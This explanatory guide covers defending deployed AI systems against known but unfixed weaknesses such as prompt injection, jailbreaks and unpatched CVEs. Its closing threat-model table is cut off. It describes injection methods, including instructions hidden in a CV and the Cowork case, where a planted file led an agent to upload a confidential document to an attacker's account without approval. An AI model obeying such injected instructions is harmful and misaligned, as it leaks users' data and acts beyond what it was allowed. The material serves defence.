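# Defending deployed AI systems against attackers who use known, unfixed weaknesses

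## What known, unfixed weaknesses in AI systems are

A known weakness in an AI system is a publicly described way to make the system do something that the organisation running it forbids. The description may be a formal notice from the software's maker, a research paper or a forum post, and attackers read these as well as defenders. The weakness is unfixed as long as the method still works on that system, which may be for a few days or permanently.

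Most current AI systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software surrounds the model, including a web page or mailbox that receives requests, code that assembles the model's input, connections to databases and email, and the server underneath. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems as models inside many layers of traditional software, and points out that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is part of the AI. These systems therefore have two kinds of weakness. A software flaw is a fault in the ordinary code or settings around the model, and correcting the code or setting removes it. A model weakness is a way to misdirect the model through its inputs. Retraining or filtering can make such misdirection rarer, but nobody has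 shown that either removes the weakness.

Operators and suppliers share the work of defence. An operator is the organisation that runs the system for its own staff or customers, regardless of who built the model. A supplier makes the model, product or software that the operator runs, and only the supplier can change it at the source. For example, a small firm that rents a model over the internet and connects it to its own customer database is an operator. It probably has a dozen suppliers, including some it has never heard of.

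### Terms from ordinary software security

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. In plain terms, secrets leak, data or behaviour goes wrong, or the product stops working. An exploit is the method, often a short program, that puts a vulnerability to use. A patch is the supplier's corrected code. One of the worst things a software flaw can allow is remote code execution, in which an attacker elsewhere on the network runs programs of their choice on the victim's machine. The attacker can then usually reach whatever the flawed program could, such as stored passwords and customer records.

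The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly described software flaw an identifier made of a year and a number, such as CVE-2026-33017, so that suppliers and operators know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many of them are the suppliers of the affected products. Under the rules, they should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether a given organisation should deal with it first.

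The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog of flaws known to have been used in real attacks, which gives a hint of how urgent a flaw is. The catalog grows slowly. AhnLab's *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) counts 75 entries added in the second quarter of 2026, some of them related to AI.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers have found and defenders have not, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare. An operator has only its general precautions against a zero-day. Once a flaw is public, the operator can look for it and act, but so can every attacker who had not known of it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) uses the firm's own list of exploited flaws, which includes far more than CISA's and has nearly 500 for the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities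 Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that for 23.43% of those, evidence of exploitation dated from the day the CVE was published or earlier. The real share is probably higher, since attacks through unknown flaws are hard to notice, but defenders still seem to have had some public warning in most cases.

### One email through one company

Take Pellwick, an invented company that sells camping equipment online. It runs three AI systems, each with one known weakness.

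- An email assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends replies. It is open to prompt injection: instructions placed in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, that it follows against its user's wishes.
- A workflow builder, on Pellwick's own server and reachable from the internet, lets staff drag blocks together to make automated AI tasks. The product is Langflow, which is real and open source, in a version older than 1.9.0. It therefore contains CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that lets a stranger run code on the server without logging in.
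- A public chat service on Pellwick's website answers questions about tents and stoves, using a model that a supplier hosts. Someone has published a jailbreak for that model, meaning an input by which users make a model produce what its supplier has trained or configured it to refuse.

A customer writes to ask where her tent is. Pellwick's own code, the application, takes the message from the mailbox and adds it to a standing set of instructions, the system prompt, which might include being polite and never giving out another customer's details. The application sends the combined text to the model, which outputs a request to use a tool, in this case a lookup in the order database. The application performs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends it all to the model again. This time the model outputs a reply, which another tool mails to the customer. A model connected to tools so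 that its output causes actions is called an agent.

Things can go wrong at every step on that route. The application, for example, may fail to check permissions. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) describes a case in Open WebUI, a popular interface for chatting with models. Users with viewing rights could change which messages were pinned at the top of a channel, because the code checked for read permission instead of write permission. The harm was slight, but the same mistake in code that fetches orders could expose one customer's address to another. Kaspersky sorts the common faults in AI software into poor access control, poor login and authorisation checks, and injection, where hostile input ends up as part of a command. All of these are familiar from older web software.

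The tools that AI agents use add their own weaknesses. Many agents connect to tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 95 CVEs for MCP servers in 2025, after almost none before, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. Over 60% of these are injection flaws. The data that tools return may also contain instructions from a stranger, and CIRCL's reference entry on prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, advises treating any outside source that may hold untrusted data as potentially malicious. Operators who run their own copy of a model face other risks. Some kinds of model file can carry code that runs when the software loads them, and faults in the drivers for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most models run on) can let a program break out of the compartment meant to confine it.

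Some weaknesses involve no coding mistake. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* warns that Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, requires no login by default. That may be harmless on a home laptop, but on a server that anyone can reach, it lets anyone in. The CVE rules advise numbering authorities to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but advise against doing so for well-understood changes that an authorised user makes to the settings. So if a Pellwick engineer opens the workflow builder to the internet to work from home, no public notice will warn the company, and it will have to find the exposure itself.

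### One stream of tokens

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both come from how a language model takes in text. The system prompt, a customer's email and a database result all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. From the sequence x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), and nothing in this formula records who wrote each token. The surrounding software picks a next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

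Suppliers insert markers to show where the operator's instructions end and other material begins, and they train models to give those instructions more weight. However, the markers are also tokens, and this weighting is a learned tendency. It usually holds, but an attacker needs only one wording for which it fails.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model follows it as an instruction although it arrived as data. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later read. Anyone who can email Pellwick can attempt this. A message might ask the assistant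 to look up somebody else's order and put the details in its reply. Whether that succeeds depends on the model and on whether the lookup tool will open any order or only the sender's own. Pellwick can restrict the tool to the sender's orders through ordinary programming, without outside help.

Security people with a background in web software often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, but the comparison breaks down at the important point. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. A careless web shop inserts whatever a visitor types in the search box directly into the text of a command. Because the database interprets the whole text, a visitor can type something that ends the search term and begins a new command. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the application sends the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's words separately. The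 structure of the command is already set, so the database can only treat those words as a value to search for.

AI systems can also have conventional software flaws. LiteLLM, gateway software that passes requests on to models from many suppliers, had an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208. Expel lists version 1.83.7 as the fix, and installing it removes the flaw.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. When it reads an email, the email has to influence its output, and does so through the same computation as the instructions. David C lists the defences researchers are working on (detecting suspicious text, labelling data as data, and training models to prioritise instructions over data) and observes that they all try to impose this separation on a technology that lacks it. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is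 a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. A classical confused deputy can be repaired, but he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and exploits the same stream. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* defines a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses the constraints a supplier has trained into the model. Suppliers train a model on examples of requests it should decline until a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of such a request. A refusal is very likely when a request resembles those examples, but it may be less likely when the request is oddly phrased, split into pieces or set within a long role-play, and the user can keep trying. A supplier may also place a separate filter before or after the model, which the user must then get past as well.

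In practice, jailbreaks and prompt injection differ in who gets hurt. If someone jailbreaks Pellwick's chat service, they get forbidden material and Pellwick is embarrassed, or worse if the material helps someone do harm. Prompt injection against the email assistant hurts customers who did nothing except place an order. One message can combine both, and an attacker may well use a jailbreak to get an injected instruction past the model's training.

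### Fixes not installed, not supplied and not known

Pellwick's Langflow server is still vulnerable because a publicly available fix has not been installed. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 25 March 2026, so attackers had already used it somewhere. The operator can do nearly everything needed alone, by installing version 1.9.0 or later and keeping the server off the internet until then. The supplier has done its part if the fix is complete. If it is not, the CVE rules let an authority give any remaining weakness a new identifier. With a hosted product, the supplier instead installs the fix on its own servers for every customer at once. The operator cannot speed this up and often cannot find out that anything was wrong.

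In other cases the supplier has not produced a fix. A researcher may publish before the supplier is ready. Kaspersky describes one who, in the second quarter of 2026, released details of several flaws in Windows components, most with working exploits, before any of the flaws had a CVE identifier. The supplier may also have stopped fixing an old product, which is common enough that CVE records have a tag for it, "unsupported-when-assigned". Only the supplier can issue a corrected version that everybody can install. Without one, an operator can use a stopgap, which blocks or limits use of the weakness without removing it, such as switching off the affected feature or closing the network route to it. The operator can also replace the product. If the software is open source, a capable operator can repair its own copy, but must then maintain that repair through every later update.

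The last possibility is that nobody knows a full fix. Prompt injection is one such weakness, and Sinha and colleagues add adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool image classifiers. Researchers have studied those for over a decade with little progress on making classifiers robust. Ordinary computing has similar weaknesses. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general patch, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which steers traffic between the networks of the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. The industry manages both by patching particular exploits where it can, making attacks harder and using several layers of defence. Only the supplier of an AI model can retrain it so that attacks succeed less often. Limiting what the model can do is up to the operator, who decides which tools the email assistant has, whose orders it can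 open, and whether a person approves a reply before it goes out. Neither can remove the weakness entirely, and David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

Pellwick's chat service shows that a weakness can belong under two of these headings. The published jailbreak is a particular input, and the supplier could train the model against it next week; until then, it is a weakness whose fix has not been supplied. Jailbreaks in general have no known full fix, and somebody will probably publish another after the retraining. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating the unpatchable weakness as a class and each particular way of using it as a separate vulnerability. An operator who confuses the two may think the supplier's announcement about one jailbreak applies to all of them.

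### What a count of CVEs leaves out

Girnus and colleagues, at the security firm Trend Micro, found 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024 and 4.42% of the 48,164 CVEs published in 2025. They searched a database of CVE records for keywords, had a language model check each match, and took their final figures on 28 January 2026. The count depends a good deal on what this method treats as AI-related. From 2018 to 2025, the full period they studied, about half of the AI-related entries concern GPUs and similar hardware and their drivers, and an operator that rents its model over the internet has no such hardware to patch.

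A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a set of cooperating AI programs to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and judged 1.57% of them relevant to AI. Girnus and colleagues' figures for the same years work out to about 3.3%. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) gives a newer and faster-growing figure of 935 recorded vulnerabilities in AI and LLM services in the second quarter of 2026. Kaspersky also draws on a Russian database and GitHub's advisories, so its figure should not be treated as part of the same series as the others.

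All these counts underrepresent attacks on the AI itself. In Maugeri's sample, two thirds of the AI-relevant records describe traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on. Attacks on the AI itself make up only 0.52% of all records, although prompt injection and jailbreaks affect practically every language model in use. The CVE rules allow records for AI flaws, since they forbid an authority to decide based on the type of technology alone. But a record must name an affected product, and the rules advise against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability. A supplier could reasonably classify most jailbreaks as such bypasses.

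Suppliers also get to decide first what counts as a vulnerability in their own products. OpenAI (2025), which is a numbering authority, excludes jailbreaks and similar model behaviour from its CVE policy and directs reports of them elsewhere. It also generally assigns no identifier to faults on its own servers. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model has still applied its parameters as trained, and that the failure lies in the application, which did not detect or limit the hostile input. This view suits NVIDIA's interests as a supplier of models, but most repairs do have to be made in the application. AI guidance drafted for the CVE Board (2025) likewise says that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

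Prompt injection vulnerabilities occasionally receive CVE numbers. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303 in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record identifies the versions that fix the problem, so operators could install an update. Such an update can block one route by which an injected instruction reaches one store of data, but it does not give the model a way to tell instructions from data.

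Even then, Pellwick's email assistant would not get a CVE identifier, because it is Pellwick's own program and the rules advise against assigning identifiers for products that were never publicly available. Someone who searched the CVE list for the company's three weaknesses would find only the one in Langflow.

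## Why weaknesses stay open after a warning

A public warning leads to a repair only if someone tells the supplier, the supplier accepts that there is a fault and corrects it, and then every operator installs the correction. If the weakness is in a model, nobody may know how to correct it. The process can stop at any of these steps, usually because someone has a reason that seems sensible from their position. An operator should find out where it stopped, because waiting is useless if the supplier doesn't intend to write a fix.

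### Reports with nowhere to go

Suppliers learn of many weaknesses from outsiders. Those that want such reports publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which says what outsiders may test and where to report what they find. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for these policies at 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, the companies' own sites, and the standard file in which websites publish security contacts.

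The researchers found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, at 96 of the companies (36%). They may have missed a few, but they checked at least three places for each company, and a stranger with a flaw to report would probably check fewer. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies whose main product is a data science or machine learning platform. The researchers suggest that such platforms are harder for attackers to reach than a public chat application, and that many of the companies without a channel are young and have put growth ahead of security procedures.

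A reporting channel is of limited use if the supplier does not regard the weakness as reportable. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Among policies that took a position on the weakness in question, 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 1 of 7 accepted reports of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). With so few policies, two or three companies changing their position would shift these proportions considerably. The contrast with older kinds of fault is clearer, because all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it.

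Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons that suppliers give for excluding AI weaknesses. Eight suppliers wanted more evidence of harm, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, and five objected that such faults do not reproduce reliably. That is a real difficulty, because the software around a model usually picks each next token partly at random. An input that works once in twenty attempts is hard to handle for a team used to bugs that appear every time. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI says it excludes problems in a model because they are not standalone faults that it can fix directly.

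A supplier may refuse to pay a bounty for these reasons and still repair the weakness. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI weaknesses. But when a weakness is "out of scope", the person who found it has less reason to report it privately, and the operator has no promise of a repair.

How a supplier treats a report can depend on its wording. Piao and colleagues found that suppliers were more likely to accept an AI weakness when their policies defined it by the protection it breaks, such as one customer's data being open to another, than when they used a label such as "jailbreak". Suppose a strange email makes Pellwick's assistant disclose someone else's order, and its engineers trace part of the fault to a supplier's product. They should begin the report with the disclosed order, because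 a report headed "prompt injection" may go to a team that handles complaints about rude chatbot replies.

Many AI products are also built on another company's model. Someone who jailbreaks the chat service on Pellwick's website may not know which model it runs on, and Pellwick cannot retrain that model. The researchers recommend that a company in this position either forward relevant reports to the model's supplier or name the AI services it depends on and point to their policies. This advice is for companies that sell AI applications, but an operator can do the same with a contact page and someone to read the messages.

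A supplier's refusal may also become outdated. The researchers found 205 AI-related changes to disclosure policies between 2018 and August 2025, most of them late in that period. At least twenty companies made such changes in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025, including seven that addressed AI weaknesses for the first time. The bank Nubank described its exclusion of LLM applications as temporary. Checking a supplier's current policy is worthwhile before concluding that it will not consider a report.

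### When the supplier disputes the flaw

Sometimes a supplier receives a report of a weakness and replies that its product is working as intended. The longest-running example in AI software concerns Ray, an open-source framework that spreads heavy computing work, such as training a model, over a cluster of machines. Anyscale develops Ray and sells a hosted version of it. In the open-source version, anyone who could send a request to the part of Ray that accepts jobs could run any code on the cluster without logging in. This weakness received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023. TechTarget reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale.

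Researchers published five flaws in Ray together. Anyscale fixed four but declined to fix the fifth, a missing login. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run code on request and that the security boundary lies outside the cluster. On this view, the owner must keep strangers off the network that leads to the cluster, and the missing login gives people already inside no abilities beyond those Ray is meant to provide. Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back for fear that users would trust it too much and neglect the network. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of security.

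This argument has some merit, because plenty of software is safe only on a private network and a weak login can encourage carelessness. But it depends on operators following the documentation, and many did not.

In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that attackers were using Ray's missing login to steal secrets and run cryptocurrency miners, which earn money with the victim's computing power. Anyscale responded with a tool for checking a cluster's settings, and its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) describes the victims' clusters as misconfigured. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, in which attackers took over exposed clusters in November 2025 and used Ray's own scheduling features to spread from machine to machine. These attackers may have been active since September 2024. They kept processor use to about 60% to avoid notice. After GitLab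 removed the account they used to distribute their software, they moved to GitHub within days.

How many operators were exposed is uncertain. Censys, a firm that scans the internet, reported 315 affected Ray hosts in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), while Lumelsky and Elbaz recall thousands of exposed servers at the time. For November 2025, they give both 200,000 and 230,000 and call the growth tenfold, which does not fit a starting point of a few thousand. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some as vulnerable or already compromised. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks. The large figures are therefore a poor guide to the number of victims, although the campaigns are well described.

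Anyscale took two years after the CVE to change course and add a built-in login to Ray, in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025. The login uses a token, a secret string that every machine in the cluster shares. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, presented it as a missing layer in Ray's security and wrote that it would ship as "an opt-out", which suggests that it would be on by default. In fact it was off by default, and it was still optional when Saglam (2026) wrote about it in August 2026, in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. An operator who had read only the announcement could easily have believed that upgrading was enough.

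According to Ray's current documentation, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. An operator can still turn it off with one setting, so operators should check both the version and the setting. They should also keep the cluster off the open internet in any case, because the documentation warns that the login token is sent in readable form over an unencrypted connection.

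The flaw that prompted Saglam's August post further undermines Anyscale's original argument against a login, which it feared would give users false comfort. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page send commands through the visitor's browser to a copy of Ray running on the same computer. The attack could therefore reach developers who had kept Ray on a private network and never opened anything to the internet. Saglam calls the login token a direct and effective control against such attacks because the page cannot read or guess it.

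The dispute also affects the records operators rely on. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, marks the flaw as "disputed", and its description includes the supplier's position that the report is irrelevant. In November 2025, the security firm VulnCheck obtained a second identifier because Ray 2.52.0 shipped with its new login switched off. The CVE Program withdrew the identifier within a week because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, it conflicted with the older CVE and the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under the supplier's own security model. The programme's rules advise treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but here it gave more weight to the supplier's account of what its product was meant to do.

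Operators often manage flaws by looking up which version fixes each one. Lumelsky and Elbaz point out that CVE-2023-48022 had no such version. A team that only installs available upgrades could be fully up to date and still have a cluster that runs code from anyone who sends it. When a supplier disputes a flaw, someone has to read the objection, work out what it assumes about the operator's network, and check whether the assumption is true.

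### A known fault in a new product

A supplier can also acknowledge a fault, leave it unfixed and build something new on top of it. Anthropic's chat product for its Claude family of models can run code for users in an isolated environment. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to get a user's files out of that environment. Anthropic acknowledged the problem but did not fix it, according to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

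In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that helps office workers with everyday tasks and can work directly in folders on their computers. It used the same code environment, and two days later the security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration that Cowork had the same fault. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of property documents, then adds a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, the model follows the hidden instructions and sends one of the confidential documents to the attacker, without anyone having to approve the transfer.

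The isolated environment should have stopped the file from reaching the attacker, since it blocks connections to almost every outside address. However, it allows connections to Anthropic's service, where customers can store files, and the attacker was also a customer. The injected instructions included the attacker's access key, so the file was sent to a trusted address but stored in the attacker's account.

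This attack combines a model weakness with a software flaw. The model followed instructions that it found in a document, and nobody knows how to rule that out. The network rule allowed uploads to an address regardless of whose account received the data. That was a design decision, and ordinary code could probably change it, for example by allowing uploads only to the account of the person using Cowork. A stronger model makes the injection harder but doesn't fix the network rule. PromptArmor showed the attack on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and then managed a similar theft with Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injection better.

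At launch, Anthropic responded by warning users that Cowork was a research preview with unique risks. It advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and asked them to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor noted that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought it unfair to ask people who do not program to recognise such actions. The criticism seems right for this attack, in which the user sees a document go in and an analysis come out. Still, releasing a preview with a warning is a familiar way to learn how people use a product, and some companies will knowingly accept the risk.

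PromptArmor tested Cowork in its first days, and Anthropic can change its servers without customers noticing. Anyone using Cowork should therefore ask Anthropic whether the environment can still send files to an account other than the user's own. Customers of any supplier that builds a new agent on an existing product can usefully ask which of the old product's reported faults the new one shares. Ordinary software has a similar problem when a supplier fixes a fault at one entry point but not at another.

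Suppliers that encourage reports can still neglect the faults reported to them. Piao and colleagues place Anthropic among the nine companies most supportive of AI vulnerability reports, with clear rules and an explicit invitation to researchers. A well-run channel gets a report to the right person, but that person still has to compete for resources with everything else the company wants to build that month.

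### When nobody knows a full repair

Even a willing supplier cannot completely fix some weaknesses. In December 2025, David C suggested that prompt injection may be one of them. OpenAI took a similar view that month when it wrote about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thought it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

These judgements carry some weight because one comes from a government agency that does not sell models and the other from a supplier that would surely prefer to announce a fix, but neither is a proof. David C writes about current models and mostly hedges, with phrases such as "may never". His argument would lose its basis if a future design kept instructions and data apart inside the model, but no such design exists yet, so operators cannot plan around it.

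People disagree about how far partial repairs can go. Piao and colleagues contrast OpenAI's position that such problems are a poor fit for bug bounties with Anthropic's decision to extend its bounty to jailbreaks, in the hope that safeguards will improve with attention. The two companies may not disagree much about the facts, since a supplier can believe it will never stop every jailbreak and still pay people to find the ones that work on many questions at once. For an operator, this kind of progress means that fewer attacks succeed after each update, but there is no date by which the problem will be fully fixed.

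A claim that a weakness cannot be fixed also needs careful reading, because it can be too broad. Nobody can currently guarantee that a model will ignore every hostile instruction, but it may still be possible to prevent a particular harm. In the Cowork case, the route out of the isolated environment was a design choice, as is the range of orders that Pellwick's lookup tool will open. If a supplier responds to a report by saying that prompt injection is an unsolved problem, the operator should ask what the injected model was able to reach, since permissions are a design choice too. David C similarly advises people buying protection to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it.

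### Fixes that operators do not install

Once a fix exists, any remaining delay is due to the operator. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, according to CyberScoop, examines how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover software of all kinds, and AI products are a small part of it.

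The two measures probably count different things, so a median of 43 days need not mean that at least half of the flaws get fully fixed. Verizon's analysts describe the median as going "by detection", which appears to mean that each affected machine counts separately. An organisation that quickly patches ninety-nine of its hundred affected machines still hasn't fully remediated the flaw, and an attacker can still exploit it on the last one.

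The data come in part from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised remediation records, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Organisations that pay for such software are probably better at patching than those that do not, so patching overall may be worse than these data indicate.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data on the decline predate the recent surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Defenders were already falling behind, so AI-assisted attackers are an unlikely explanation. CyberScoop quotes a different one: "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". The median organisation also had more KEV flaws to deal with than in the previous year.

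A slow patching process is much less dangerous if it begins when the fix appears. A fix for Ray's browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, came out on 26 November 2025. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it. An operator that began upgrading when the fix came out and took the median 43 days would have finished in early January, seven months before the listing. One that waited for the listing and then took 43 days would have finished at the end of September.

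Saglam's advice on this flaw lists places where an old version of Ray may survive an upgrade. Programmers often pin a version, meaning they set a project to keep using that exact release so that nothing changes unexpectedly. Teams also build servers from stored images, which contain whatever versions were current when someone made them, and researchers keep notebook environments running for months. An operator can upgrade the copy everyone knows about, then bring the old version back the next time a server starts from an old image. AI teams are probably more exposed to this than most because they run many experiments and like to be able to repeat them exactly.

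An upgrade can also break a working system. From version 2.61, every machine in a Ray cluster and every program that connects to it, including monitoring tools, needs the same token, or the cluster will reject it. A worker machine without the token fails as soon as it starts. Ray's documentation advises operators to arrange how they will distribute the token before they upgrade. This makes the upgrade a small project that someone has to find time to do and test, when other work has deadlines. Some operators will stay on the old version, and others will upgrade and then turn off the token check to get the cluster running again.

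### Who pays for a weakness left open

Most of these decisions are easier to understand when one considers who would have borne the loss. In the Ray campaigns, Anyscale could have added a login, but the cluster owners bore the cost of the attacks. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, a powerful GPU that the attackers sought out, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that rate, running eight of them for thirty days would cost the victim between about $17,000 and $23,000, not counting losses from any stolen passwords. By contrast, the hosted clusters that customers rented from Anyscale already required a login. This shows that the people who depended on the free version had the least influence over when it would become safer, though not that the company's stated reasons were insincere.

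Suppose repairing a weakness costs C and that, without the repair, an attack will happen with probability p and do total damage L, of which the party able to make the repair would bear only ℓ. That party saves money by repairing if C < p × ℓ, but the repair is worthwhile for everyone taken together if C < p × L. When C is between p × ℓ and p × L, the weakness stays open even though closing it would be cheaper overall.

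Pellwick can be on the wrong side of this as easily as a supplier. Say that upgrading Langflow and testing the workflows costs £1,500 in staff time, and that a break-in would do £60,000 of damage, mostly to customers whose details leak, with £10,000 falling on Pellwick. If the managers put the chance of an attack at 10%, their own expected loss is £1,000, and they will postpone the upgrade. The expected loss to everybody is £6,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

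The result depends heavily on p, however, and people tend to guess it from how often they remember being attacked. Some neglect that looks like a problem of incentives therefore comes from underestimating the risk. Pellwick's server is on the open internet with a flaw that attackers are already using elsewhere. If the real chance is 50%, the company's own expected loss is £5,000, and the upgrade pays for itself even if the managers don't care about their customers.

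Fixing a weakness takes more than programmers' time. Requiring a login by default breaks existing customers' systems, and a stricter model may refuse legitimate requests. Delaying a release also loses sales. Piao and colleagues think AI suppliers may be following the software industry's habit, which the late security researcher Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites already depended on SQL but few had protected themselves, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins.

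### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act changes

Making suppliers pay for more of the damage, or fining them for leaving a fault in place, could give them more reason to fix it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, uses fines. It applies to hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, including remote processing that a product needs to work. Products must reach the market with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted, these requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

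A duty to report starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. When a supplier learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on sale, so it should help operators who currently learn of attacks from the press.

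The Act most directly addresses the lack of channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Suppliers will have to publish a contact address for vulnerability reports and adopt a disclosure policy. Many of the 96 companies without a channel in Piao and colleagues' sample would need to do this if they sell covered products in the EU. The rule on default settings is also relevant to cases like Ray's. If a commercial product runs code for strangers by default, its supplier would find it hard to defend that by pointing to a warning in the documentation. But open-source software that nobody supplies commercially falls outside these requirements, and the organisations that maintain it have lighter duties. How the Act treats a free framework backed by a company may depend on the details of the business.

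The Act is a poor fit for prompt injection. It defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness in a model, and attackers can exploit this one. Read literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would keep every product with an LLM that reads outside material off the market, which is unlikely to happen. The requirements apply according to the supplier's own assessment of the product's risks, and suppliers will probably argue that prompt injection is a remaining risk that they have reduced as far as they can. The Act may do more about particular routes to harm that a supplier can close, such as the open path out of Cowork's environment. PromptArmor's finding alone would not have triggered the reporting duty, because a researcher's demonstration is not an attack.

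The Act does not require operators to install security updates. Suppliers must provide them and, where suitable, make them install automatically unless the user opts out. This should help with laptops and office software, but it will help less with servers, where operators often prefer to choose when to update. The Act does not cover Pellwick's email assistant, because the company built it for its own use and has never put it on the market. If the assistant's order lookup opens the wrong customer's record, no supplier has to report or fix the flaw.

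## How to model a motivated attacker

Whether Pellwick should upgrade its Langflow server this week or next quarter depends on p, the chance of an attack, which its managers guessed from memory. A better estimate starts with who might attack, what they want and what an attempt would require. A threat model is a written description of such a person, specific enough to help someone choose between defences. "Hackers may target our AI" is too vague to be a threat model because it would justify any purchase.

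### What to write down

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and say these should reflect the whole system, not only the model inside it. An operator can make this list more practical by splitting capabilities into access (what the attacker can reach before the attack begins) and budget (money, time and skill). Adding the attacker's tolerance for being caught and gain from success helps predict whether an attack will happen. The operator can then usually leave out strategy, because most attackers will take the easiest route that their access and budget allow.

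For Pellwick's three systems, the entries might look like this.

| | Email assistant | Workflow builder (Langflow) | Public chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A fraudster | Someone who takes over servers in bulk | A curious visitor |
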